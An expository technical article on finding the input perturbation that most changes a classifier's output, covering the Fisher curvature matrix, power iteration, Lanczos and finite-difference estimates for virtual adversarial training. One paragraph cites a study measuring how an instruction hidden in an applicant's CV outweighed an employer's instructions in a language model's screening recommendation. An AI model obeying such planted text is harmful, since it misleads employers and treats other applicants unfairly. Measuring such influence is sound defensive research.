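# Estimating the input perturbation that most changes a model's output, cheaply enough for training

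## What the most sensitive direction is

A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each of several classes. Small changes to the input of the same size can have very different effects on these probabilities, depending on their direction. The most sensitive direction at an input is the one in which a short step of fixed length changes this output distribution most. It depends on both the input and the model's weights, so using it in training means recomputing it for every example at every update.

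The most sensitive direction was first used for regularisation, which means stopping a model from fitting accidents of its training sample. Models whose output varies smoothly around each training input tend to do better on new inputs, and a simple way to get smoothness is to add random noise to the input and train the model to give the same answer as before. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) note in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that networks smoothed this way often remain vulnerable to a tiny change in one particular direction. Smoothing equally in every direction makes little sense if the output changes sharply in only one, so they find that direction and smooth the model along it.

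Finding the most sensitive direction doesn't require labels, because it only involves comparing the model's output before and after perturbing the input. Smoothing the output along that direction therefore also works on unlabelled data. Miyato and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with labels for only 4,000 images. Its test error was 14.87% with smoothing along the estimated sensitive direction and 18.56% with smoothing along random directions.

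*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a language model's output depends on one stretch of its prompt. It perturbs the numerical vectors that represent that stretch and estimates how far the distribution over the next word moves. In the paper's job-screening example, an instruction hidden in an applicant's CV scored 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, against 27 for the employer's instructions. The score combines all directions instead of finding the most sensitive one, but it uses the same local curvature.

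The idea in its present form dates from 2015. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss on the correct label. In *Distributional Smoothing by Virtual Adversarial Examples*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) kept the worst-case perturbation but defined it without the label. They looked for the small input change that moves the output distribution furthest from its current value. The model's own probabilities replace the missing label, hence the word "virtual" in virtual adversarial training (VAT). The 2017 paper clarified the objective and added a direct comparison with random perturbations. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use this direction to build training examples in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*.

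### Probabilities, divergence and a small example

Write x for the input, I for the number of values in it and C for the number of classes. A network first computes one score per class, the logits z₁, …, z_C. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)).

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them. The Jacobian J is the C × I matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each input value.

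A model with two inputs, three classes and logits that are linear in the input is small enough to work out by hand. Raising the first input by one unit adds 2 to the first logit and subtracts 1 from each of the others. Raising the second input by one unit does not change the first logit, adds 1 to the second and subtracts 1 from the third. The columns of J are therefore (2, −1, −1) and (0, 1, −1). At the input of interest, the probabilities are p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

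Now add a perturbation r to the input, with a Euclidean length of at most ε, the radius. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved:

D(r) = Σ_k p_k(x) log [ p_k(x) / p_k(x + r) ].

The output divergence D(r) is the average, over labels drawn from the original distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between a label's old probability and its new one. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In the small model, a step of 0.1 along the first input changes the probabilities from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to about (0.574, 0.213, 0.213), giving D = 0.0112. The same step along the second input gives (0.499, 0.276, 0.226) and D = 0.0025. By this measure the first input matters more than four times as much, though we have yet to show that no direction that combines inputs gives a larger D for the same step size.

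### Why the gradient gives no direction

The gradient of a function is the vector of its slopes, one for each input value, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. At r = 0, the gradient of D(r) is zero, so it gives no direction. This is because D is never negative and equals zero at r = 0, which makes r = 0 a minimum, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum. Calculating the gradient directly gives −Σ_k p_k ∇log p_k = −Σ_k ∇p_k, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Miyato and colleagues therefore could not use the linear approximation from label-based adversarial training, where the loss for a given label has a nonzero gradient at r = 0 that gradient-sign perturbations use.

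With the first-order term gone, the second-order term of the Taylor expansion decides:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where the curvature matrix H holds the second derivatives of D at r = 0. It is a symmetric matrix of I rows and I columns. Miyato and colleagues assume that the output is twice differentiable almost everywhere, which is enough for the expansion at nearly every input.

What remains is to find the r of length at most ε that makes rᵀHr largest. An eigenvector of H is a vector that H stretches without turning, Hv = λv, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_I, which can serve as axes. Order them so that λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, and write r = a₁v₁ + … + a_I v_I. Then

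rᵀHr = λ₁a₁² + … + λ_I a_I² ≤ λ₁(a₁² + … + a_I²) ≤ λ₁ε².

Both inequalities become equalities when r lies entirely along the first axis. The maximiser is therefore r = εu, where u, the dominant direction, is the unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ₁. The largest divergence within the radius is about ½ε²λ₁. Wei and colleagues get the same value from the Rayleigh–Ritz theorem. For any unit vector d, the Rayleigh quotient dᵀHd is the curvature along d and never exceeds λ₁, so an estimate of u is better the closer its Rayleigh quotient is to λ₁.

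To second order, −u changes the output as much as u does, so the most sensitive direction is determined only up to sign. If the two largest eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors is equally sensitive, and none is more sensitive. The result also depends on measuring the size of r by Euclidean length; a limit on the change to each pixel gives a different maximiser.

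### The curvature matrix from first derivatives

Second derivatives of a deep network look forbidding, but at r = 0 most of them cancel. Let δ be the change in the logits that r causes, and q the probabilities at x + r. Substituting the softmax formula into D gives

D = log Σ_k p_k exp(δ_k) − Σ_k p_k δ_k.

The derivative of this with respect to δ is q − p. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to r is Jᵀ(q − p), with J taken at x + r. Differentiating once more produces two terms:

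Jᵀ(diag(q) − qqᵀ)J + Σ_k (q_k − p_k) ∇²z_k.

The first contains only first derivatives of the logits. (Here diag(q) is the matrix with q on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.) The second contains the second derivatives of each logit, weighted by q_k − p_k, and at r = 0 every one of those weights is zero because q = p. Hence, with no approximation,

H = JᵀFJ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The second term reappears when r is not 0. It is also present at r = 0 in the curvature of a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a fixed label, because its weights are then p_k minus 1 for the correct class and p_k for the others.

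A unit step along d changes the logits at the rate Jd, and dᵀHd is the variance of the entries of Jd, with entry k weighted by p_k, the probability of class k. If a step raises all the logits by the same amount, this variance is zero and the output does not change. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) state as a theorem that H is the variance of the Jacobian under the model's output distribution.

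In the small model, H can be computed by hand. Along the first input, the logits change by 2 with probability 1/2 and by −1 with probability 1/2, so the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 2.25. Along the second, they change by 0, 1 and −1 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.5. The covariance between the two sets of changes is zero. So H = diag(2.25, 0.5), with dominant direction u = (1, 0) and λ₁ = 2.25. Every slanted direction has a Rayleigh quotient below λ₁; halfway between the axes, for example, it is 1.375. For steps of 0.1 along the two inputs, the quadratic formula predicts divergences of 0.01125 and 0.0025, which are very close to the exact values.

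The factor F also explains why confident outputs have little curvature. With the same J but p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), λ₁ falls from 2.25 to 0.18. Low curvature does not always mean that a region is stable and robust, though Zhang and colleagues treat a small variance as a sign that it is. Multiplying every logit of the small model by 20 does not alter the inputs at which the predicted class changes, yet λ₁ at the original input drops to about 0.007. Curvature at a point describes only short steps from that point, and a saturated softmax can make it small even though the class boundary has not moved.

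They also bound the top eigenvalue by the largest p_k(1 − p_k) times the squared spectral norm of J (the spectral norm is the greatest length J can give a unit vector). The printed bound is too small. In the small model it is ¼ × 6 = 1.5, but the true eigenvalue is 2.25. Each row of F has p_k(1 − p_k) on the diagonal, and the absolute values of its other entries add up to the same amount, so the safe factor is 2 p_k(1 − p_k), which raises the bound to 3. Their list of network components includes the 2 in its entry for the softmax.

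### The same matrix as an average of label gradients

There is another route to H, through quantities that every training program already computes. The label gradient g_k is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for label k with respect to the input. For a softmax output it equals Jᵀ(p − e_k), where e_k has a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere. Take the outer product g_k g_kᵀ, the matrix of all products of pairs of entries, and average it over labels drawn from the model's own distribution:

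Σ_k p_k g_k g_kᵀ = Jᵀ [ Σ_k p_k (p − e_k)(p − e_k)ᵀ ] J = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J = H.

Štorek and colleagues derive the middle step, the average over labels that yields diag(p) − ppᵀ, for the next-word distribution of a language model.

For the small model, the label gradients are (−1.5, 0), (1.5, −1) and (1.5, 1). Weighted by the predicted probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, they sum to zero, so the gradient vanishes again. The weighted average square is 2.25 in the first coordinate and ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 in the second. The products of the two coordinates, −1.5 and 1.5, have equal weight and cancel. These averages are the entries of the same H as before. The Rayleigh quotient along a unit vector d is thus the mean squared slope of the loss along d, with each label weighted by its predicted probability. The dominant direction is the one along which the loss is steepest on average, whether it rises or falls.

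Such an average is called a Fisher information matrix. In machine learning, that term usually refers to derivatives with respect to the weights, but here they are with respect to the input, so the matrix has been given several names. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, call it the local data matrix, and *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) uses the name "data information matrix". *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) identifies it, as above, with the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. Grementieri and Fioresi also omit the factor of ½ from the quadratic expansion, which doubles the predicted divergence but leaves every direction unchanged.

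For short steps, many divergences give the same u. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, measures the KL divergence in the reverse order, from the perturbed distribution to the original, and obtains the same second-order term. For the wider family of f-divergences, which average some function of the ratio between two probabilities, his expansion has the same matrix multiplied by a constant, which does not change u.

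### How many directions matter

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that it does not send to zero. F has C rows, but its rank is at most C − 1 because it sends the vector of all ones to p minus p times the sum of the probabilities, which is zero. The rank of H = JᵀFJ cannot exceed the rank of F. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* explains the limit by noting that the C output probabilities sum to one, so only C − 1 of them can vary freely.

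With two classes, the bound limits H to rank one. H equals p₁(1 − p₁)wwᵀ, where w is the gradient of z₁ − z₂, so the dominant direction is w scaled to unit length.

The bound is severe for image inputs. Grementieri and Fioresi tabulate the sizes for common data sets. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 150,528 values per image, so at most 999 independent directions have any curvature and at least 149,529 have none. H is therefore generally only positive semidefinite, meaning it can have zero eigenvalues, although the 2015 paper calls it positive definite. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) concludes that an attack on a classifier can affect the output only through the perturbation's components along eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues. This is strictly true only for infinitesimal steps, since H changes as the input moves.

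Grementieri and Fioresi followed the flat directions over longer distances in a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Moving along these directions, which are at right angles to those with curvature, added noise to the images. The images soon became meaningless to people, but the network kept classifying them with high confidence.

The rank bound also shows why a random direction is a poor choice. The average Rayleigh quotient of a random unit vector is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by I. Even if all 999 possible non-zero eigenvalues in the ImageNet case were as large as λ₁, a random direction would on average have less than 0.7% of the curvature along u.

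In a language model, the classes are tokens (words and word fragments), and one can perturb the hidden state, the vector from which the last layer computes the logits. Zhang gives the matrix for this case as Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where W, the weights of the last layer, replaces J. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so the bound of C − 1 doesn't limit the rank of H, and H may have full rank. The curvature can still be far larger in some directions than in others, so u is still worth finding.

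### Why the direct route fails

For the small model, we can read u directly off H. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues dismissed the obvious procedure for a real network, building H and computing its eigenvectors, because the number of entries grows as I² and the work of a full eigendecomposition grows as I³. For a single image of ImageNet size at a single training step, H has about 22.7 billion entries, or some 90 gigabytes at four bytes each, and I³ is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵.

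When there are few classes, the low rank of H makes it possible to find u without decomposing H directly. Wei and colleagues scale each label gradient by the square root of its probability and place the results side by side in a matrix A with I rows and C columns. Then H = AAᵀ, while AᵀA is only C by C and has the same non-zero eigenvalues. If w is the top eigenvector of the small matrix, with AᵀAw = λ₁w, then H(Aw) = A(AᵀAw) = λ₁Aw, so Aw points along u. For the small model, AᵀA has eigenvalues 2.25, 0.5 and 0. According to Zhang and colleagues, this decomposition takes on the order of IC² + C³ operations, which at ImageNet size is more than 20,000 times fewer than I³.

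Those figures exclude the work of computing A, which requires a gradient for every class at every input. Each gradient takes its own backward pass through the network, so an input needs ten passes for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet, while an ordinary training step needs one. The shortcut is therefore exact and practical for a handful of classes, but becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. Miyato and colleagues instead used power iteration, an approximation that doesn't need a separate gradient for each class. It starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by H, without ever constructing H explicitly.

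## Finding the direction by power iteration

Power iteration has three steps:

1. Draw I independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution and divide them all by the length of the vector they form. This gives a random unit vector d.
2. Compute Hd, divide it by its own length, and let the result be the new d.
3. Do step 2 K times in all, and return εd as the perturbation.

Drawing the entries of the starting vector from a Gaussian makes every direction equally likely, whereas drawing them uniformly from an interval would make directions near the diagonals of the input space more likely. Miyato and colleagues draw a new vector for each example in each batch. They approximate Hd with a gradient, which adds a small error that the convergence proof doesn't account for.

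### Why it converges

Write the random start in terms of the eigenvectors, d = a₁v₁ + … + a_I v_I, with v₁ = u. Each multiplication by H multiplies the component along v_i by λ_i, so K multiplications give

H^K d = a₁λ₁^K u + a₂λ₂^K v₂ + … + a_I λ_I^K v_I.

Rescaling changes only the length of this vector, so rescaling K times has the same effect as rescaling once at the end, but doing it at every step keeps the numbers from overflowing or vanishing. Dividing the expression by λ₁^K leaves the component along u at a₁ and multiplies the component along each v_i by (λ_i/λ₁)^K. If λ₁ is strictly larger than λ₂ and a₁ is not zero, the other components approach zero as K grows, leaving only the component along u. Since H has no negative eigenvalues, a₁ keeps its sign, and the iteration converges to whichever of u and −u is nearer to the starting vector.

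For the rate, let θ_K be the angle between u and the vector after K steps. Its tangent is the length of the part perpendicular to u divided by the length of the part along u:

tan θ_K = √(a₂²λ₂^(2K) + … + a_I²λ_I^(2K)) / (|a₁|λ₁^K) ≤ (λ₂/λ₁)^K tan θ₀.

With only two eigenvalues this is an equality, and the tangent is multiplied by exactly λ₂/λ₁ at each step. In the small model with H = diag(2.25, 0.5), the factor is 2/9. Starting from d = (0.6, 0.8), the first multiplication gives (1.35, 0.4), which rescales to (0.959, 0.284).

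| Steps K | d | Tangent of the angle to u | Cosine | dᵀHd | Share of λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.800) | 1.333 | 0.600 | 1.130 | 50% |
| 1 | (0.959, 0.284) | 0.296 | 0.959 | 2.109 | 94% |
| 2 | (0.998, 0.066) | 0.066 | 0.998 | 2.242 | 99.7% |

After one step, the vector is 16.5° away from u, but the curvature along it is already 94% of the maximum. With two eigenvalues, the shortfall as a fraction of the maximum is (1 − λ₂/λ₁) sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the vector and u, so it is roughly proportional to θ² when θ is small.

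An extra step never lowers the Rayleigh quotient. After K steps, the quotient is an average of the eigenvalues, with weights proportional to a_i²λ_i^(2K). The next step multiplies each weight by λ_i², which moves weight towards the larger eigenvalues.

### One step in thousands of dimensions

Two input dimensions are an easy case. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/√3072 = 0.018 along u, and the angle between them is roughly 89°. If λ₂ is half of λ₁, the bound guarantees only that the tangent falls from about 55 to 28 after one step, which leaves an angle of 88°.

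This is far too pessimistic, because the bound uses the same shrink factor, λ₂/λ₁, for every other component. In a ten-class model, at most nine eigenvalues are non-zero, so the components along the other 3,063 eigenvectors vanish in the first multiplication. Grementieri and Fioresi describe these flat directions as the ones at right angles to every class's label gradient. Hd is a weighted sum of label gradients, so it has no component along them.

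The remaining vector is a random vector in nine dimensions. The components of a Gaussian vector along nine perpendicular axes are independent Gaussian numbers, so one step on 3,072 inputs gives the same distribution of results as one step from a random start in a nine-dimensional space. The typical component of that random start along u is 1/√9, or a third.

If the start has equal components along all the eigenvectors, and the other eight non-zero eigenvalues are each half of λ₁, one step raises the curvature along d from 0.16% of the maximum to 67%. With the same start, the curvature after one step is at least 66% of the maximum whatever the other eight eigenvalues are, and it is lowest when they are all about 0.44 λ₁. If all 3,072 eigenvalues could be non-zero, it could be as low as 12%.

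With two classes, one step finds the direction exactly. H is then p₁(1 − p₁)wwᵀ, so Hd = p₁(1 − p₁)(wᵀd)w, which points along w unless d is orthogonal to w. The guarantee is weaker with more classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same calculation with 999 eigenvalues gives a lowest share of 18%.

### When the output is a vocabulary

The rank bound does not help in this way with a language model's hidden state, where H may have full rank. With 4,096 dimensions, for example, all 4,096 eigenvalues can be non-zero. The first multiplication then shrinks the unwanted components but may not remove any of them, and the lowest possible share after one step is 11%.

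That figure arises only when thousands of eigenvalues have nearly the same middling size. If the eigenvalues fall off steadily instead, the number of dimensions hardly matters. For example, if the i-th eigenvalue is λ₁/i, a start with equal components reaches 73% of the maximum curvature after one step and 96% after two, whether there are 4,096 dimensions or a million. *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Approximating Extreme Eigenvalues* (Tropp, 2021) measures this decay with the stable rank. For a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is zero, the stable rank is the sum of (λ_i/λ₁)^(2ν) over all i, for a chosen ν. With ν = 1 and eigenvalues λ₁/i, this sum stays below 1.65 in any number of dimensions. For a start with equal components, the squared cosine with u after one step is exactly one divided by the sum with ν = 1.

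Concentrated output probabilities can produce such a spectrum. Suppose m tokens hold all but a fraction η of the probability. Since dᵀHd is the variance of the rates at which the logits change along d, it splits into the variance among the m likely tokens and a remainder. The first part corresponds to a matrix of rank at most m − 1. The remainder is at most ηR², where R is the largest difference between any two logits' rates of change along any unit vector. So at most m − 1 eigenvalues exceed ηR². If ten tokens share 99.9% of the probability, at most nine eigenvalues exceed R²/1000. If λ₁ is well above that level, one step works about as well as in a ten-class classifier. For example, λ₁ is R²/4 when two tokens each have probability one half and their logits move apart at rate R.

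Concentration on a single token doesn't help in this way, because with m = 1 even λ₁ is at most ηR², so all the curvature involves the improbable tokens. If their small total probability is spread over thousands of tokens with different gradients, many eigenvalues can be similar in size. How often real language models are in either situation has to be measured.

### How many steps

When λ₂ is close to λ₁, K needs to be large only if the aim is to find u itself. The table below assumes nine dimensions, a starting vector with equal components along all nine eigenvectors, and the other eight eigenvalues equal to λ₂.

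| λ₂/λ₁ | Steps to come within 15° of u | Share of λ₁ after one step | Share of λ₁ after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 93% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 23 | 91% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 235 | 99% | 99% |

When the top eigenvalues are nearly equal, power iteration takes hundreds of steps to converge to u, but stopping early loses almost nothing because the output is nearly as sensitive along the other top eigenvectors. Stopping early loses the most sensitivity when the gap between the eigenvalues is moderate. O'Leary, Stewart and Vandergraft (1979) showed in *Estimating the largest eigenvalue of a positive definite matrix* that the Rayleigh quotient is often close to λ₁ after very few iterations, even for a large matrix with poorly separated top eigenvalues.

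Del Corso (1995), in *Estimating an Eigenvector by the Power Method with a Random Start*, cites a bound by Kuczyński and Woźniakowski on the error in the eigenvalue. After K steps on an n × n matrix, the average relative error falls like ln(n)/K, whatever the matrix's eigenvalues. No such bound exists for the eigenvector. For any fixed number of steps, she constructs matrices on which the root-mean-square sine of the angle between the estimate and the true eigenvector stays arbitrarily close to √(1 − 1/n), its value for a random vector. Those matrices have n − 1 equal eigenvalues just below λ₁, so every direction has nearly the maximum curvature. This failure is harmless in training, where the aim is a perturbation that changes the output a lot, but it matters to someone who wants to interpret the direction itself.

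Training and measuring smoothness therefore call for different values of K. In experiments on synthetic data, *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) used one step to train networks and five to measure how smooth the trained networks were. Instead of fixing K, one can stop iterating when the Rayleigh quotient dᵀHd stops rising. Checking this takes no extra multiplication by H, since the quotient is the inner product of d with Hd, which the next step already needs.

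Only the ratios of the eigenvalues affect convergence, so multiplying H by a constant makes no difference. Grementieri and Fioresi saw the sum of the eigenvalues drop rapidly late in training on MNIST. If all the eigenvalues shrank by the same factor, power iteration would need the same number of steps, as long as the products Hd remained accurate.

### Bad starts and ties

Power iteration never reaches u from a start exactly perpendicular to it, but a random start has probability zero of being exactly perpendicular. A start close to perpendicular needs extra steps. From d = (0.001, 1) in the small model, the tangent of the angle to u begins at 1,000 and is still 2.4 after four steps, and the vector comes within 45° of u only at the fifth. Until then, the Rayleigh quotient can stay near 0.5, the smaller eigenvalue, and a stopping rule based on it would end the iteration too early.

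Mildly bad starts are common. In nine dimensions, about one random vector in five has a cosine below 0.1 with u. Del Corso shows how such starts slow average convergence when λ₁ is a single eigenvalue. The mean sine of the angle shrinks like K(λ₂/λ₁)^K, but the root-mean-square sine shrinks only like (λ₂/λ₁)^(K/2), half the usual rate, because squaring gives more weight to rare starts almost perpendicular to u. In training, a bad start spoils the estimate for one example at one update, and the next visit to that example uses a new random vector.

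A label gradient can be a worse start than noise because it can be exactly perpendicular to u, even though it has no flat components to remove. If the second input of the small model had three times its former effect on the logits, H would become diag(2.25, 4.5) and u would become (0, 1), but the gradient for the most probable label would still be (−1.5, 0). Power iteration from this gradient would stay on the first axis and never reach u.

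If λ₁ = λ₂, the iteration still converges to the direction of the starting vector's projection onto the plane of the two eigenvectors. Different random starts then give different directions with the same curvature. Two runs can therefore disagree without either having failed, so a check should compare their Rayleigh quotients as well as their directions. Del Corso finds that ties speed up convergence to the set of top eigenvectors, because a random vector is less likely to be nearly perpendicular to a plane than to a line.

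Even when u is otherwise unique, its sign depends on the random starting vector. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* checks whether the perturbation increases the loss on the correct label and reverses the vector if it doesn't. This check requires a label, which virtual adversarial training doesn't need.

### Reusing the previous vector

If a matrix has changed only slightly since the last estimate, the vector from that estimate is a much better starting point than a random one. Spectral normalisation, a technique for stabilising the training of image generators, relies on this. It divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which it estimates with one power-iteration step per training update, starting from the vector produced at the previous update. One step is enough because the weights change little between updates, so the error shrinks over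 many updates.

Warm starts, which reuse the vector from the previous step, don't work in ordinary training because the next batch contains other images, each with its own curvature matrix H. One could store a vector for every example and reuse it when the example returns, but by then the weights have changed over a whole pass through the data. The stored vectors would take about 0.6 gigabytes for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and about 600 gigabytes per million images at ImageNet size. Random shifts and flips of the images, a common form of data augmentation, would also misalign each stored vector with its image's pixels. Warm starts do make sense for studying one input under fixed weights, or for following a model through small changes to a single input.

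### Lanczos iteration

The Lanczos algorithm keeps all the vectors that power iteration computes and discards along the way. Starting from the same d, it returns the unit vector with the largest Rayleigh quotient in the Krylov subspace, which consists of all linear combinations of d, Hd, H²d, …, H^q d. To find this vector, the algorithm builds an orthonormal basis for the subspace, expresses H in that basis as a (q + 1) × (q + 1) matrix, and computes the small matrix's top eigenvector. Because the subspace contains H^q d, the result's Rayleigh quotient is at least as large as that of the vector found by q steps of power iteration. Lanczos needs one more multiplication by H than power iteration, to apply H to the last basis vector.

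Lanczos improves on power iteration because it can weight the eigenvectors more freely. Every vector in the subspace has the form φ(H)d for some polynomial φ of degree at most q, so its component along v_i is a_iφ(λ_i). Power iteration always uses φ(λ) = λ^q, but Lanczos can use a polynomial that is nearly zero at the unwanted eigenvalues and large at λ₁. If H has at most q + 1 distinct eigenvalues, some polynomial is zero at all of them except λ₁, and Tropp proves that the method then finds λ₁ exactly with probability one. In the small model, d and Hd span the whole input space, so after two multiplications Lanczos returns u itself, while power iteration reaches 99.7% of the curvature.

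For ten classes, H has at most ten distinct eigenvalues, including zero, so q = 9 gives the exact answer, but this takes about as many multiplications as the direct method needs label gradients. The advantage is larger when there are many classes and moderate accuracy is enough. Without any assumption about the gap between eigenvalues, the q needed for a relative error of e in λ₁ grows like 1/√e for Krylov methods and like 1/e for power iteration. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore takes about ten times as many multiplications with a Krylov method and a hundred times as many with power iteration. Tropp's bound depends only logarithmically on the number of dimensions. It gives an expected error of about 10% at q = 5 for a ten-class model, and at q = 10 for a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions.

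Lanczos doesn't help a method limited to one multiplication, because choosing the best combination of d and Hd already requires the product H(Hd). For image inputs, the best combination would hardly differ from Hd, because nearly all of d lies in flat directions and adding some of it back would lower the Rayleigh quotient. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* reports mixed timings for the two methods on this matrix. With every class included, Lanczos was slower than power iteration on both CIFAR-10 (0.30 seconds against 0.28) and ImageNet (58.6 against 47.8). With classes sampled at random from the model's output distribution, Lanczos was faster on CIFAR-10 (0.15 seconds against 0.25) but slower on ImageNet (7.23 against 3.15). These figures give no clear reason to prefer Lanczos for finding a single direction, though they don't contradict the theory,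 since running times also depend on the implementation.

Parlett, Simon and Stringer (1982), in *On estimating the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm*, recommend the method for large matrices when low accuracy is enough. They also discuss misconvergence, in which the estimate settles for a while at a smaller eigenvalue, so it is still possible to stop Lanczos too early.

### Further directions

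Deflation finds the second most sensitive direction by replacing H with H − λ₁uuᵀ. This matrix has the same eigenvectors as H, but its eigenvalue along u is zero, so its top eigenvector is the second most sensitive direction. Power iteration can run without building the matrix, because its product with d is Hd − λ₁(uᵀd)u. In the small model, deflation leaves diag(0, 0.5), and a single step gives (0, 1).

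The subtraction has to be repeated at every step. Suppose the estimate of u is (0.998, 0.066), from the two steps above, and the second search only starts at right angles to it, from (−0.066, 0.998). This is already a good estimate of v₂, but each multiplication by H enlarges its small component along u by a factor of 4.5 relative to its component along v₂. After two multiplications, the component along u is larger. Even with repeated subtraction, an error in the first direction carries over into the second and then into the later ones.

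Deflation also starts each search from scratch, whereas Lanczos iteration uses its small matrix to estimate several leading eigenvectors from one set of multiplications. Lanczos is therefore the more natural choice for finding several sensitive directions at an input, and *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* suggests it for this purpose. In a ten-class model, either method can find at most nine such directions.

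## Multiplying by the curvature matrix without building it

Power iteration, Lanczos iteration and deflation use H only through the product Hd, for one vector d at a time. This curvature–vector product is the rate at which the gradient of D changes along d, so a gradient taken at a nearby point is enough to estimate it.

Write ∇D(r) for the gradient of D at the perturbation r. Since H holds the derivatives of ∇D at r = 0, a step of length ξ along the unit vector d changes the gradient by about ξHd:

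∇D(ξd) = ∇D(0) + ξHd + terms of order ξ².

Solving for Hd gives the usual finite-difference formula, [∇D(ξd) − ∇D(0)]/ξ, which for most functions takes two gradients. Here ∇D(0) is zero, for the same reason that the gradient gave no direction in the first place, and one gradient is enough:

Hd ≈ ∇D(ξd)/ξ.

The probe length ξ sets where to take the gradient, while the radius ε sets the size of the finished perturbation. Power iteration rescales its vector at every step, so Miyato and colleagues skip the division by ξ and replace d with ∇D(ξd) scaled to unit length. The division is needed only to estimate the Rayleigh quotient or λ₁.

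As shown earlier, the gradient of D is Jᵀ(q − p), where q holds the probabilities at the shifted input and J is the Jacobian there. A program computes p at x and holds it fixed, computes q at x + ξd, and backpropagates q − p to the input. Both evaluations must use the same function. If dropout or batch normalisation behaves differently between them, q − p no longer approaches zero as ξ does, and the remaining difference can be larger than the change caused by d.

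The one-gradient formula doesn't work for a loss with a fixed label, whose gradient at r = 0 is usually not zero. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, use it for such a loss, arguing that adversarial training makes the gradient nearly vanish at the training inputs. If some gradient g remains, the formula returns g + ξHd, which for small ξ is g plus a little noise. They average this over Gaussian probes d to reduce its variance, but d and −d are equally likely, so the Hd term averages to zero, leaving g plus higher-order terms. Their attack did work on MNIST, where one adversarially trained network had 92.8% accuracy under a standard iterated-gradient attack and 0.0% under theirs. Since the curvature term cancels, the attack more likely worked because averaging smooths the loss.

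### The error from a long probe

Truncation error comes from the terms of order ξ² and above that the formula leaves out. In the small model, with d = (0.6, 0.8), the exact product is (1.35, 0.40). For small ξ, the estimate is approximately (1.35 − 0.24ξ, 0.40 − 0.36ξ), so the error grows in proportion to the probe length. The table gives the full calculation for d and for the opposite start −d, with the sign of the second result reversed so that the two can be compared.

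| ξ | Estimate from d | Angle to u | Estimate from −d | Angle to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | (1.350, 0.400) | 16.5° | (1.350, 0.400) | 16.5° |
| 0.01 | (1.348, 0.396) | 16.4° | (1.352, 0.404) | 16.6° |
| 0.1 | (1.323, 0.364) | 15.4° | (1.370, 0.436) | 17.6° |
| 1 | (0.957, 0.120) | 7.2° | (1.170, 0.591) | 26.8° |
| 10 | (0.150, 0.000) | 0.0° | (0.150, 0.100) | 33.7° |

The truncation error hardly matters up to ξ = 0.1. At ξ = 1, it happens to turn the estimate towards u for one of the two starts, d and −d, and away from u for the other. A random start is equally likely to be either.

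At ξ = 10 the softmax has saturated, so the probe no longer multiplies by H. Nearly all the probability in q is on the most probable class k at the far end of the probe, so q − p is close to e_k − p and the result is close to the label gradient for that class with its sign reversed. That class is the first when starting from d, and its label gradient (−1.5, 0) happens to lie along u. It is the third when starting from −d, with label gradient (1.5, 1).

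Central differences remove the leading error by probing in both directions:

Hd ≈ [∇D(ξd) − ∇D(−ξd)]/(2ξ).

The ξ² terms are the same in both gradients and cancel, so the remaining error shrinks like ξ². Central differences give (1.34996, 0.40000) at ξ = 0.01, and even at ξ = 1 they give (1.063, 0.356), which is 18.5° from u. The formula doesn't require ∇D(0) to be zero, so it would also have worked for Li and colleagues' label loss. But it needs a second gradient, which in training is better used for a second step of power iteration, since central differences only make the first step more exact.

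Truncation error behaves less smoothly in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The logits of such a network are linear within each of many small regions of the input space, and J jumps at the boundaries between regions. The ReLU networks that Miyato and colleagues use are still twice differentiable almost everywhere, because the boundaries take up no volume. But a probe of finite length can cross boundaries, and each crossing can add an error that a central difference does not cancel.

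Shorter probes cross fewer boundaries, but this also has a drawback. A unit that is switched off at x contributes nothing to H, even if a step of 0.01 would switch it on. The finished perturbation has a much larger radius and crosses many boundaries, so a moderately long probe can capture effects that the exact curvature at x omits.

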